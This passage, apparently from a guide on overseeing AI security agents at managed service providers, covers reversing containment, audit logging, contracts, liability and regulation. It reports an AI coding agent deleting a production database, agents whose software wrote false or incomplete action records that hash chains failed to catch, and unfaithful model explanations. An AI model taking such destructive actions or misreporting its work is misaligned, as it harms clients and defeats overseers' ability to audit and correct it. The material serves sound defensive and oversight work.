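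These results are encouraging but hard to evaluate. Malik works for Microsoft and is reporting on a system he helped to describe and promote. The paper also doesn't state how many incidents the agents handled, so an unnecessary repair rate just under 5% could mean nearly five mistakes in 100 cases or nearly 5,000 in 100,000.

The first two steps and the last would suit a managed service provider well. The check for spare equipment would be especially useful, although it would often fail, because a cloud company has many routers while the factory may have only one production server. Automatic restoration is riskier in security work than in router repair, because an intruder may try to get back in after a machine is restored.

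### Reversing an action

#### Recording the earlier state

Before each action, the provider's software should record the current state of whatever it is about to change. If the agent disables an account, the record should show whether the account was already disabled. Otherwise, when the provider re-enables every account that a faulty rule affected, it may also restore access for someone who left the firm last year.

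The record of each action should also identify the rule and the case behind it. If a faulty rule isolates 25 computers, an analyst can then find them all with one search. One of them might be infected for an unrelated reason, so she can immediately release only those with no other signs of infection and should examine the rest.

#### Automatic expiry

Some products end an isolation automatically. Check Point's automatic isolation lasts one day by default, according to its *Isolate potentially Infected Endpoint Security device (enforced by Endpoint)*. Microsoft's automatic isolation also has a time limit and a built-in release.

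Automatic expiry frees a wrongly isolated laptop that everyone has forgotten about, but it is dangerous if the laptop is infected and nobody has cleaned it. An isolation that starts on Friday evening could expire on Saturday evening, with the malware still there and the office empty. A provider could use a short expiry when the evidence rests on a single rule, and require an analyst to approve the release when the evidence is stronger. The expiry period should start when the isolation takes effect, since Defender may not reach an offline computer for days.

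#### Restoring the finance account

The gateway disabled the accountancy firm's finance account at 02:27, and payroll has to run at 06:00. Re-enabling the account takes one command, but doing only that could let the intruder back in. The analyst and the firm's contact go through these steps:

1. The analyst confirms that the hidden mailbox rule is gone. She looks for anything else the intruder may have added, such as a second factor, a forwarding address or an application with access to the mailbox.
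2. The contact resets the password, and the analyst revokes all sessions again in case disabling the account left one open.
3. The provider's software restores the account to its recorded state, apart from the password and anything the intruder added.
4. The partner signs in from his usual computer and confirms that the payroll program works.
5. The agent watches the account closely for several days and alerts an analyst to any sign-in from an unfamiliar device.

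The software should test the result of every containment and every reversal. *Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, a practitioner's set of examples, has the software check the security product for the computer's isolation status after an isolation, then try to connect to the computer from a test machine. After a release, the same checks should give the opposite results. The document also requires an immediate review of the rules whenever an automated action causes unintended harm.

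#### When the repair tool stops working

The Datto RMM incident disabled the product that many providers would have used to repair the affected computers. A provider needs a second way to reach its clients, such as by phone, with written instructions that an employee can follow during the call. The instructions and the clients' phone numbers shouldn't be stored only on systems that the agent can isolate.

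Excluding management tools from containment altogether is risky because intruders can use them too. The November intruders installed unauthorised copies of a legitimate one. In May, Kaseya gave customers the narrower option of allowing one exact version of its file, identified by its hash. An intruder's altered copy wouldn't match the hash, but neither would Kaseya's next update, so the provider has to add each new version before installing it.

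### What nobody can undo

Some actions destroy information. In 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds, according to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*. PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, recovered the data and then made deletions reversible for 48 hours. Although this wasn't a containment action, the same delay would make sense for an agent that removes suspicious files. The agent can quarantine a file immediately and leave permanent deletion to a person.

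Containment can also destroy evidence. Stopping a program or restarting a computer erases what was in its memory, which may have shown how the intruder got in. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) has a scoring guide that penalises agents for overwriting logs or removing evidence. A separate score for speed credits agents for blocking a suspicious connection before inspecting it further. Isolating the computer is often a good compromise because it cuts off the intruder but leaves the computer on, so an analyst can still copy its memory through the security service.

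Early containment can leave analysts with less evidence even if nothing is deleted. Rapid7 warns that premature containment may leave them without the context of the attack. If the agent isolates the first infected laptop at the factory, the intruder may stop activity on two other compromised computers that nobody has found yet. That is rarely a reason to leave the laptop connected, but an analyst should search the other computers before telling the factory that the intrusion is over.

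Reversing a containment action also doesn't make up for lost time. Releasing the factory's server restarts production but doesn't recover the output lost while the server was isolated. If the clinic has sent patients home, reconnecting the front-desk computer doesn't restore their appointments, and some may wait weeks for new ones.

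## Recording and auditing what the agent did

The morning after the intrusion, a partner at the accountancy firm may ask why the finance account stopped working at 02:27. The provider's records should let someone who wasn't there, such as the partner or an outside auditor, judge whether the action was justified and see who agreed to it.

### What the record must hold

The provider's software should write one record for each action. The table shows the records for the revocation at 02:10 and for disabling the account at 02:27.

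| Field | 02:10 | 02:27 |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The accountancy firm, by tenant number | The same |
| Case and workflow | 4519, stolen session | The same |
| Agent | The firm's stolen-session agent, with its exact model and prompt versions | The same |
| Rule applied | Matrix version 7: the agent may revoke sessions alone | Matrix version 7: ask the firm first |
| Evidence seen | Copy of the sign-in entry, with its session number | Copies of both sign-in entries and the entry for the mailbox rule |
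| Exact command | Revoke all sessions | Disable the account, with the command's hash |
| Target | The finance account, by its unique number | The same |
| Approver | Nobody, because the firm pre-authorised the action | The firm's registered contact, by phone |
| Result | Microsoft accepted the command | Account disabled, and a test sign-in failed |
| Reversal | None needed | Password reset and account enabled at 05:20 |

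The second revocation, the removal of the mailbox rule, and every blocked action each need their own record. If the agent tries 40 times to isolate the factory's server and the policy check blocks every attempt, something is wrong with the agent, but a list of completed actions wouldn't show it.

Rules change, so without the version numbers, an auditor in June might judge a March action by June's matrix. The record should also include copies of the evidence rather than links to it, because Microsoft keeps Entra's activity logs for only 7 to 30 days, depending on the client's licence.

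Systems outside the agent should write most of this record. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* argues that a policy layer should make and record the decision to allow an action, without relying on the model's reasoning. In this provider's system, the policy check would record the rule, the gateway would record the approval and the command, the tool would record the result, and the agent would add only its explanation.

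### Making a promise checkable

A provider might tell clients that "a person approves every account our agent disables". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim like this until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding whether the claim is true.

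A version that meets this test might read: "For every account the agent disabled at the accountancy firm in March, the gateway's log contains an earlier approval of that exact command by someone authorized to approve it under version 7 of the matrix." The firm's own Entra log would supply the list of disabled accounts.

If the gateway's log is complete, one disabled account with no approval contradicts the claim that the agent disabled accounts only with approval. Supporting the claim takes more work because the auditor has to confirm that the list of disabled accounts is complete and match every account to an approval. If the provider has lost the gateway's log for one night, the auditor can't tell whether the accounts disabled that night were approved.

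In an example Zhao constructed, an agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window. The company's policy requires an approval from a separate authorisation server, which has none for this email. The click doesn't count, because the agent's own software recorded it and it wasn't the approval the policy required.

### Where the records are

| Record | Where it is | Who can usually read it | Kept for |
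|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's action records | The provider's systems | The provider, and the client if the contract says so | As long as the provider chooses |
| Azure activity log | The client's subscription | The client, and the provider if it has a reader role | 90 days in the portal |
| Entra sign-in and audit logs | The client's tenant | The client, and the provider if it has a suitable role | 7 to 30 days |
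| Activations of eligible Lighthouse roles | The provider's audit log and the client's activity log | Each side reads its own log | 90 days in the client's portal |
| Changes to GDAP relationships | The provider's Partner Center account | The provider | Not stated |

According to Microsoft, when a technician activates an eligible role in Azure Lighthouse, the provider can see the activation in its own audit log and the client can see it in the delegated subscription's activity log. An agent with a permanent role has nothing to activate, so the client sees only what the agent does with the role.

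The client and the provider can each see only part of the audit record. When a provider's technician signs in to a client's tenant, Microsoft may hide part of the network address and the device details, so the client has to ask the provider for them. According to a reply in the Microsoft forum thread *GDAP and Purview Audit*, a provider can't use GDAP to read the client's Purview audit logs, which cover email and files, so the client has to search them and share the results.

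### Matching the provider's report against the client's logs

A client should compare the report with its logs in both directions. For the night of the intrusion, the accountancy firm would do the following:

1. Look up each action from the provider's report in its own logs. If the logs don't show an action, it may have failed, or the report may be wrong.
2. List every change that the provider's identities made that night, and look for each one in the report. If a change isn't there, the provider has to explain it.

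Microsoft explains that the client can find the provider's staff in the sign-in log by filtering for "Service Provider" and comparing each user's home tenant with the tenant they entered. Microsoft also tells Lighthouse customers that Azure's activity log shows the name of the user who acted, but not the user's tenant or role. The client therefore needs a list of names from the provider to identify its staff in that log.

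The firm can link entries in different logs through identifiers that Microsoft puts in its access tokens. A token identifier connects a sign-in to the requests made with that token. A session identifier connects a sign-in to everything that happened in the same session, so the firm can see which emails and files the intruder touched. The "correlation ID" is less reliable because the software that signs in supplies it, and Microsoft can't guarantee its accuracy.

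When a task is marked "completed," the client should still check its logs for the change. According to Microsoft's *Managed detection and response*, someone at the client marks a manual task as done in the Defender Experts portal by pressing a button, which doesn't prove that the change was made.

#### What a shared identity hides

Suppose a provider's agent and three of the provider's analysts share one service principal at a client clinic. The clinic's log shows that the service principal disabled an account at 03:40, but the provider's report doesn't mention the action. The agent may have acted without recording it, the provider may have lost the record, an analyst may have acted by hand, or an intruder may have stolen the credential and used it. The clinic's log looks much the same in all four cases, because a service principal signs in without a user.

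Microsoft groups similar service principal sign-ins into one row, so the clinic has to expand the row to see each one. If the agent has its own identity, the clinic can at least rule out the analysts. In AWS, the provider's software can put the case number in each session's name, which then appears in the client's log.

### Tamper-evident logs

The provider could still change its own records after a complaint. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable by linking every entry to the one before it with a hash, the short fingerprint that the gateway also uses for approvals. SENTINEL-RL's signed ledger is one example. In the design in *aiAuthZ* (2026), the software adds an entry in three steps:

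1. It gives the entry the next number in the sequence.
2. It copies in the hash of the previous entry.
3. It calculates a new hash from the previous hash, the number and the entry's content.

With invented four-character hashes, the firm's log might look like this:

| Number | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Revoke sessions, 02:10 | 0000 | 8c1f |
| 2 | Revoke sessions, 02:18 | 8c1f | 27ad |
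| 3 | Disable account, 02:27 | 27ad | e590 |

If someone edits entry 2, its content no longer produces the hash 27ad. If they replace that hash too, the new hash doesn't match the one recorded in entry 3. But someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every later hash, and the edited log will then pass the check.

Removing entries from the end is even easier. If the third entry is deleted, the first two still form a valid log, so the check can't distinguish a shortened log from one that was always short. *BioFirewall* (2026) notes this limitation in its own log.

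To fix this, someone outside the provider should hold the latest hash and the number of entries. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) calls this party a witness. The client can be the witness if the provider sends it both figures every night. The client should store them where the provider has no access, because a provider that administers the client's email could change the message. The provider could still change entries written since the last message, so it should send new figures immediately after a high-impact action.

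Each client needs its own log, because the accountancy firm couldn't check its entries in a shared log without seeing the clinic's. The provider may also have to delete personal data from old entries. In *aiAuthZ*, the hashes cover fingerprints of the sensitive content instead of the content, so the provider can erase the content and the log still passes the hash check.

#### Whether the entry was true

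A tamper-evident log can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every action. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its record and made its software write false records in 28 runs. In half the runs the software left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence the model hadn't written. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

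Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, another coding agent, rejected some of its model's replies without recording the replies or the rejections. This affected 19 of 28 runs in one part of the study, and nothing in the records showed that anything was missing.

Dai and colleagues found these faults with a second log, which separate software kept outside the agent. By checking each log against the other, they detected all 28 false records. In a later test with rules fixed beforehand, they detected 64 of 66 altered records and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones. These were short coding tasks, so the detection rates may not carry over to security work.

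Microsoft or AWS logs many of the agent's actions in a client's systems independently of the agent. Those logs don't cover what the agent read, what the policy check refused or which alerts the agent closed, so the provider needs a separate program, such as the gateway, to record these in a log that the agent's software can't change.

### Why an explanation is not proof

TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* recommends recording the model's reasoning, which is worth doing because it may reveal that the agent misread a log. But a language model produces its explanation the same way it produces any other text, and the explanation can be plausible without describing what led to the action. In SENTINEL-RL, one model chooses the action and another writes the explanation.

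Explanations can also mislead reviewers. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to identify which evidence in agents' records rested on more than the agent's own words. All three overestimated the share, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Human reviewers, judging each record by majority vote in groups of three, noticed only 37% of the altered records. An auditor therefore shouldn't rely only on reading the provider's records or having another model read them.

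A provider can test an agent's explanation by running the case again with one fact changed. If the explanation for revoking a user's sessions was that the sign-in came from a new country, the provider can change the country to the user's usual one and see whether the agent would still revoke them. The provider should repeat the test several times, since the same model can give different answers to the same input. The test only works if the provider has kept the exact evidence, model version and prompt.

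### The audit

#### Which actions to review

An analyst who didn't work on the case should review every high-impact action, such as disabling an account or isolating a server, and a random sample of the rest. For each action, the analyst decides whether the evidence supported it, whether the agent chose the right target and whether any reversal worked.

Software can check every action against the client's permissions, so this part of the audit doesn't need a sample. The software compares each action with the matrix, exclusion list and approvals in force at the time. It should be separate from the policy check so that a bug there doesn't also affect the audit.

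The size of the sample depends on how rare an error the provider wants to find. The formula for error-free test cases works here too. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error when 2% of the agent's actions are wrong:

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

The provider therefore needs to review 149 actions. If the agent took only 400 actions in the period, reviewing 124 is enough, because each review noticeably reduces the number of actions that could contain an undetected error.

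This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who misses half of them sees an error rate of 1% when the true rate is 2%, and needs to review 299 actions, about twice as many as one who catches them all. Missing half is plausible, since analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial accepted more than half of the agent's false alarms.

The auditor should draw the sample from the clients' logs where possible, because a sample of the provider's records can't include actions the provider never recorded. A single client may have only a dozen actions a year, so it can review them all.

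#### Looking for missed intrusions

Reviewing the agent's actions won't reveal an intrusion it missed, and randomly sampling the cases where it took no action isn't much better. In the earlier example of 20,000 cases, the agent took no action on 19,703, and two of those were intrusions. A random sample of 149 of those 19,703 cases would include a missed intrusion only about 1.5% of the time.

It is more productive to search all 200 clients for traces intruders often leave, such as mailbox rules that hide replies or unexpected new users. The auditor should also include any intrusion that a client, another security product or a bank discovered first. For each intrusion, the auditor checks whether an alert reached the agent, whether the agent dismissed it, and whether the policy check blocked the right action. The answer determines whether the provider has to fix a detection rule, the agent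 or the client's matrix.

### Reviewing and removing permissions

An agent's permissions can outlast the reason for granting them. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access* recommends giving every agent a named owner and an expiry date. It cites its authors' own survey of 800 IT leaders in Britain and the US, in which only 21% of organisations had controls for the identities that software uses.

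The provider and the client should review permissions together every few months. They can compare what the agent can do with what it has done since the last review, and remove the permissions it didn't need. Some permissions are for rare emergencies, so they should discuss an unused permission before deciding whether to remove it.

To review the provider's access in Azure, the client should open the "Service providers" page, because the ordinary list of role assignments leaves out the provider's users, according to Microsoft. That page covers only Lighthouse, so the client has to check GDAP, Defender, AWS and connected applications separately. It should also check whether automatic extension is on for GDAP, since neither side gets an email when somebody changes the setting (Microsoft's *GDAP frequently asked questions*).

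When the contract ends, the order of the steps matters:

1. The provider cancels pending actions, and releases isolated computers or hands them over to the client with an explanation.
2. The client gets a copy of the action records and exports its own logs before they expire.
3. The client ends the GDAP relationship and removes the Lighthouse delegations, the Defender and AWS roles, and the provider's applications.
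4. The provider deletes its stored credentials for the client and removes the client from the agent's settings.
5. The provider tries to sign in and run a harmless command through each route, and every attempt should fail.
6. The client watches its logs for the provider's identities for several weeks.

By default, a group in the provider's tenant owns any Azure subscriptions that the provider bought for the client, according to Microsoft, and ending GDAP doesn't end the reseller relationship. The client should check who owns each subscription and transfer any that it intends to keep.

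### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 establish

Clients often ask a provider for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a company's controls against criteria from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a certificate means an outside body found that the company's management system met the standard.

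Either one is useful evidence about the organisation that runs the agent. A Type 2 report might show, for example, that the provider removed former employees' access promptly and reviewed changes to its software. Neither one alone establishes that the agent revoked the right person's sessions or recognised an intrusion. A provider could follow its approval procedure for every prompt change and still approve one that makes the agent worse.

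The client should first check whether the report covers the agent. The system description in a SOC 2 report shows which services the accountant examined, and an ISO 27001 certificate states its scope. A report that predates the agent may cover only the human analysts. A SOC 2 report can also leave out the controls of suppliers, including the company that runs the model. The client should then read the exceptions, where the accountant lists controls that failed in testing.

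SOC 2 has an optional category called processing integrity, which covers whether a system's processing is complete, accurate and authorised. A provider that includes it could have the accountant test whether the agent had the required approval each time it disabled an account. Deciding whether the user was really an intruder requires judging security evidence, so the client still needs the case reviews for that.

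## Contracts, liability and legal duties

An agent that has passed its audit can still lock out an innocent user. Who bears the loss depends mostly on the contracts between the client, the provider and any second security company that covers the night shift. The law limits what liability those contracts can exclude, and gives providers some duties that no contract can remove.

### A close look at one contract

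Sophos's agreement with a customer consists of its service description of 9 October 2026 and either a signed contract or Sophos's standard terms of use. A general limit on liability would normally be in the contract or terms of use. If either conflicts with the service description, the service description prevails.

A client's authorisation covers automated actions as well as manual ones, and it can grow to include actions that didn't exist when the client gave it. Sophos may add response actions at its sole discretion, and a revised service description takes effect as soon as Sophos posts it online, provided it doesn't materially reduce the service. A provider that resells the service should check the list of response actions regularly and tell its clients about additions.

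If the customer refuses a change and the attack gets worse, Sophos is not liable for the damage. The service description does not exclude liability as plainly for an authorised change to the wrong computer. Sophos could argue that the customer accepted this risk when it acknowledged that authorised changes could disrupt its systems. The customer could reply that it accepted disruption from competent work but not from carelessness. The wider agreement may resolve this question.

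A provider that resells the service must also make sure that each client has agreed to accept all the risks in the description and any others "inherent in the Service". If a client sues Sophos and the claim results "in whole or in part" from the provider's failure to meet its obligations, the provider must indemnify Sophos by covering what the claim costs it.

If a Sophos analyst carelessly isolates the factory's production server, and the provider never warned the factory that isolation could stop production, most of the fault is the analyst's. On a literal reading of the clause, the provider would still have to cover the whole claim. A court might read the clause more narrowly, but the provider is safer if it keeps a signed consent from each client that states the risks.

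#### The service credit

Customers on the higher tier, MDR Plus, can get a credit for slow responses. Sophos commits to respond within 60 minutes in 90% of each month's high-severity and critical cases. The clock starts when its staff classify the case, so any earlier delay doesn't count. It stops when Sophos starts to contact the customer or, if it has authority to act, starts a response action. To get a credit, the customer needs:

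- more than three months below 90% in a twelve-month period
- a written request within 30 days, with evidence from logs or reports
- a subscription that continues, because the credit only reduces the next term's fee

Sophos gives the provider a credit of 5% of the fees for the previous billing cycle or $5,000, whichever is less, and the provider decides whether to pass it on to the client. For a client that pays $3,000 a month, the credit would be $150 with monthly billing or $1,800 with annual billing. A small firm with one serious case a year could never qualify, because qualifying requires late responses in at least four different months.

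The commitment also measures only speed. If Sophos disables the wrong account after four minutes, it has met its target.

### How other companies' terms compare

Secureworks gives credits for its Taegis MDR Plus service more readily. It aims to notify the client within 60 minutes of creating a security case. If a single notice takes between 60 and 240 minutes, the client receives a credit of 1/100 of the monthly fee. If it takes longer, the credit is 1/30. The client can receive at most one credit a day.

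The table compares the two for a client billed $3,000 a month. It assumes that the client has no other serious cases and that nobody takes a response action before the client hears about the case.

| What happens | Sophos MDR Plus | Secureworks Taegis MDR Plus |
|---|---|---|
| The client hears after two hours, once | $0 | $30 |
| The client hears after five hours, once | $0 | $100 |
| The client hears after two hours, once in each of four months | $150 | $120 |
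| The wrong account is disabled within four minutes | $0 | $0 |

None of these sums would cover the factory's losses from a morning of downtime. They are also weak evidence about the industry, since Sophos bought Secureworks in 2025.

Secureworks runs pre-authorised actions through playbooks that the client creates. If a playbook isolates the wrong computers, Secureworks can point out that the client created it. A client that accepts this arrangement should test its playbooks as carefully as a provider would.

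Some companies also offer a warranty. CrowdStrike (2026), in its financial report for the quarter to 30 April, describes a limited warranty that covers certain costs of a cybersecurity breach for customers of Falcon Complete, its MDR service. A warranty of this kind would probably not pay for locking out an innocent employee, because that isn't a breach in the ordinary sense.

### Who pays for a lockout on filing day

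Suppose the accountancy firm files its customers' tax returns through the finance account. At 09:00 on the last day for filing, the agent mistakes a partner's new laptop for an intruder's and disables the account, and nobody restores it until the deadline has passed. The firm reimburses its customers for $30,000 in late penalties, pays $6,000 in overtime, and loses $14,000 in profit from customers who leave. Its contract with the provider caps damages at one year's fees ($24,000) and excludes lost profit.

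Caps like this usually have exceptions. *Technology and Outsourcing 2025* (Harvey, Parks and colleagues, 2025) lists the typical ones in American outsourcing contracts, including gross negligence, wilful misconduct and breaches of confidentiality. Many states don't let a company disclaim liability for gross negligence. Definitions vary, but the term usually means a serious departure from ordinary care.

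| How the lockout happened | Provider pays | Firm bears |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's contact approved it, on evidence that would have convinced a careful analyst | $0 | $50,000 |
| An engineer's slip made the policy check use an outdated matrix | $24,000 | $26,000 |
| The provider knew that the policy check was failing and left the agent running | $50,000 | $0 |

The $50,000 depends on a court finding gross negligence and on the firm proving each loss. Even the $24,000 is uncertain, because the contract may also exclude indirect losses and a court may put the late penalties in that category. An engineer's slip would then cost the provider only the $6,000 in overtime. The firm can avoid this argument by having the contract list late-filing penalties as a recoverable loss.

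The firm's matrix requires a phone call before anyone disables an account during office hours, and the agent acted without one. Harvey and colleagues mention failure to obtain required consents as another breach that contracts may exempt from the cap. With that exception, the firm could recover the full $50,000 even if the cause was an ordinary mistake. The exception may help a client more than a higher cap would, because proving that nobody phoned is far easier than proving gross negligence.

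If another security company's software made the mistake, the client would normally still claim from the provider, because its contract is with the provider. The provider could then recover only what its contract with the software company allows. If the provider owes the client $24,000 and can recover $5,000, it bears the other $19,000. The provider should compare the liability caps in the two contracts before signing either.

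In English law, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. This could matter if wrongly isolating a device delays treatment at a clinic. The Act also requires many other exclusions in standard terms to be reasonable.

### Two lawsuits over a provider's conduct

Two large American lawsuits test how far a liability cap protects a technology supplier. Neither concerns an AI agent's containment decision.

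#### Delta v. CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike in October 2024 over the faulty update it had released that July. According to CrowdStrike, Delta's claims include breach of contract, gross negligence and computer trespass. In May 2025 a Georgia judge dismissed some of the claims but ruled that Delta could try to prove gross negligence (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025).

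Much depends on that claim, because Delta has put its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers have said the contract limits damages to single-digit millions. Delta argues that a test on one computer would have revealed the fault. A provider that releases a containment rule to all 200 clients without testing it anywhere would face much the same argument.

The case has not reached a verdict. CrowdStrike said in its report for the quarter to April 2026 that the two sides were still in discovery, the stage when they exchange evidence.

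Airline passengers also sued CrowdStrike, although they had no contract with it. A federal court dismissed their case in June 2025, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026, according to CrowdStrike. The trial court relied on a federal law about airlines, so the result is weak evidence of whether the accountancy firm's customers could sue the provider directly.

#### Clorox v. Cognizant

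Clorox, which makes household products, alleges that an intruder phoned the help desk that Cognizant ran for it, asked for credentials, and got them. Cognizant says that it didn't manage Clorox's cybersecurity and reasonably performed "a narrow scope of help desk services", according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025).

Clorox's 2013 contract with Cognizant capped damages and waived consequential damages, but it exempted gross negligence and data-related obligations. *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, by the law firm Hunton, explains that the court declined to strike Clorox's claim for about $380 million at the outset. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reported in March that the judge had dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit continue. These rulings don't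 decide whether Clorox's account is true.

Clorox's case is about giving access to the wrong person, which is a risk whenever a provider reverses a containment action. After the provider disables the finance account, someone will phone to ask for it back, and the caller may be the intruder. If the provider resets the password without asking for the code word, it makes the mistake Clorox alleges, even if the original containment was good. An agent that handles password resets also needs to ask for the code word.

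Cognizant's defence also shows why a contract should state which security decisions belong to the provider. If the contract covers only "monitoring", the provider and the client would be left arguing about who was responsible for a containment action.

### Authority and consent

#### Actual authority

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, called the principal. The accountancy firm would be the principal and the provider its legal agent. The AI system is not a legal agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, even if the program malfunctions in a way nobody expected.

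In 2024, a Canadian tribunal similarly held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its website's chatbot had given a passenger, rejecting the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible. A provider would probably also fail if it argued that its AI agent had used independent judgement.

Under the Restatement, a legal agent has actual authority to act if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to do so. The firm's matrix is strong evidence of what the firm wants. If the matrix requires a phone call before anyone disables an account, the provider has no actual authority to skip the call, even if Microsoft's software permits it.

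Authority can also be implied. A provider authorized to investigate stolen sessions can presumably read the sign-in log, even if no document says so. A clause that permits "any action needed to protect the client" is riskier, because after a costly mistake the client and the provider will disagree about what the clause allowed.

A client may also be bound by an approval it never gave. If it lets the provider act as its contact, the second security company may be entitled to rely on the provider's approval under the doctrine of apparent authority, even if the provider had privately promised to ask the client first. The client could still claim against the provider for breaking that promise.

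#### Computer misuse law

A provider that acts without the client's consent may be committing a crime as well as breaching its contract, because many countries criminalise unauthorised access to computers. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits certain kinds of access without authorisation or beyond it. It also prohibits sending a command that intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Damage includes making a system unavailable, and isolating a server intentionally makes it unavailable.

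The US Supreme Court narrowed part of the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they were entitled to obtain. The court did not decide whether only technical barriers can put something off limits, or whether contracts and policies can too. If an agent has technical permission to read files on all the factory's servers, but the contract covers only the office computers, the answer may determine whether the agent exceeds its authorised access by reading the server files.

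Under British law, whether access to a computer is authorised depends on the consent of whoever controls it. In a 1999 case under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, an American Express employee could open any customer's account but was authorised to open only those assigned to her. The House of Lords treated her access to the other accounts as unauthorised. A provider in Britain therefore can't rely on technical permission as proof of consent.

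An honest mistake is unlikely to be a crime, because the main British offences require the person to know that the access or act is unauthorised, and the American offence of damaging a computer with a command requires intent. The risk of criminal liability rises if the provider learns that its agent keeps isolating excluded servers and leaves the agent running.

Customers can also bring civil claims. Delta alleges that it had turned off automatic updates but that CrowdStrike's update reached its computers anyway, and the judge allowed Delta's computer trespass claim to continue. A client might make a similar claim if a provider ignored the client's exclusion list.

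### What insurance may cover

A provider typically buys errors and omissions insurance, which pays when clients claim for faulty work. Its clients may have cyber insurance that replaces income lost during an outage. Neither policy necessarily covers a mistaken decision by an AI agent, and insurers differ in how they treat AI.

In 2025 W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including errors and omissions, that removes cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI. A provider whose policy contains that exclusion could have no cover for its AI agent's mistakes. Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Those policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so the exclusions matter more to a clinic than to an accountancy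 firm. By contrast, in 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition added wording that expressly covers some security failures caused by AI.

These positions don't settle what happens when a defender's own agent locks out an innocent user. Before the agent starts work, the provider and the client should ask their insurers in writing:

- Does the errors and omissions policy cover an action that software chose and no person approved?
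- Does the client's policy pay for an outage when there was no intruder? One that requires a security failure might not.
- How long must an outage last before the policy pays? A waiting period of eight hours or more could rule out a lost working day.
- Does the policy cover liability that the provider accepted by contract? An insurer may refuse to pay for promises that go beyond the provider's ordinary legal liability.

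Insurance can cover part of a very large loss. CrowdStrike reports that its insurance will fully cover the settlement offers it has made to some customers over the July 2024 update, but it still recorded $18.1 million in incident-related expenses, after insurance, between February and April 2026.

A client that plans to make a claim should also check who may investigate. The free incident response included with Secureworks's service doesn't cover matters that involve insurers or need legal privilege; those require a separate engagement. Sophos excludes litigation support and evidence prepared for use in court. The client may therefore need another firm to copy the data on the affected computers before anyone cleans them.

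### Legal duties in the EU and the UK

European law mostly regulates the provider or its client, and most of it doesn't mention AI agents. The texts written specifically about agents are advisory.

| Text | Who has to follow it | How it treats AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 and Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 | Mainly medium and large managed service providers | Doesn't mention them |
| DORA | Financial companies, which pass duties to suppliers by contract | Doesn't mention them |
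| GDPR | Clients, and providers that handle personal data for them | Covers automated processing in general |
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply or use AI systems | Covers AI systems, with few duties for tools used solely for cybersecurity |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced | Medium and large managed service providers, once its duties are in force | Doesn't mention them |
| Guidance from CISA, its partners and NIST | Nobody is bound by it | Addresses them directly |

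#### NIS2

NIS2 is an EU cybersecurity directive that member states put into national law. It covers managed service providers and managed security service providers, generally those with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover. Senior managers must approve and oversee the provider's security measures. The maximum fine for a large provider must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

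Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 requires least privilege, separation of duties, logging, controlled changes and security testing. It covers access by systems as well as by people, so a provider has to manage its agent's identity and permissions even though the regulation never mentions AI agents. It doesn't specify when an agent may act alone or how accurate the agent must be.

After a significant incident, the provider must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report a month later. Several tests can make an incident significant:

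- The service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes.
- Its availability is limited for more than an hour for over 5% of its users in the EU, or for over a million of them if that is fewer.
- The provider loses more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower.

These tests are poorly suited to wrongful containment. If a faulty rule isolates 8,000 computers at 200 clients, the provider's own service may be running normally while nobody at the clients can work. A regulator could therefore decide that the service's availability was never limited. The financial test might still apply, because its threshold for a provider with 60 staff and a turnover of €8 million is €400,000. A sensible provider would ask its regulator in advance how to treat such a case.

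#### DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial businesses in the EU since January 2025. It doesn't cover ordinary accountancy firms, so it would matter to the provider in this example only if the provider took on a client such as a payment company.

That client would stay fully responsible for its own compliance. Its contract would have to describe the service, state whether the provider may subcontract, set service levels, and require the provider to help during incidents. If the service supports a critical or important function, the client would also need rights to inspect and audit the provider, and a plan for ending the arrangement.

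DORA has no separate rule for agents that take containment actions, but the contract terms it requires still apply to them. The service description should state that software may act on its own, and the provider should find out whether the company that runs its language model counts as a subcontractor. A payment company could also use its audit rights to ask for the agent's test results.

#### Data protection

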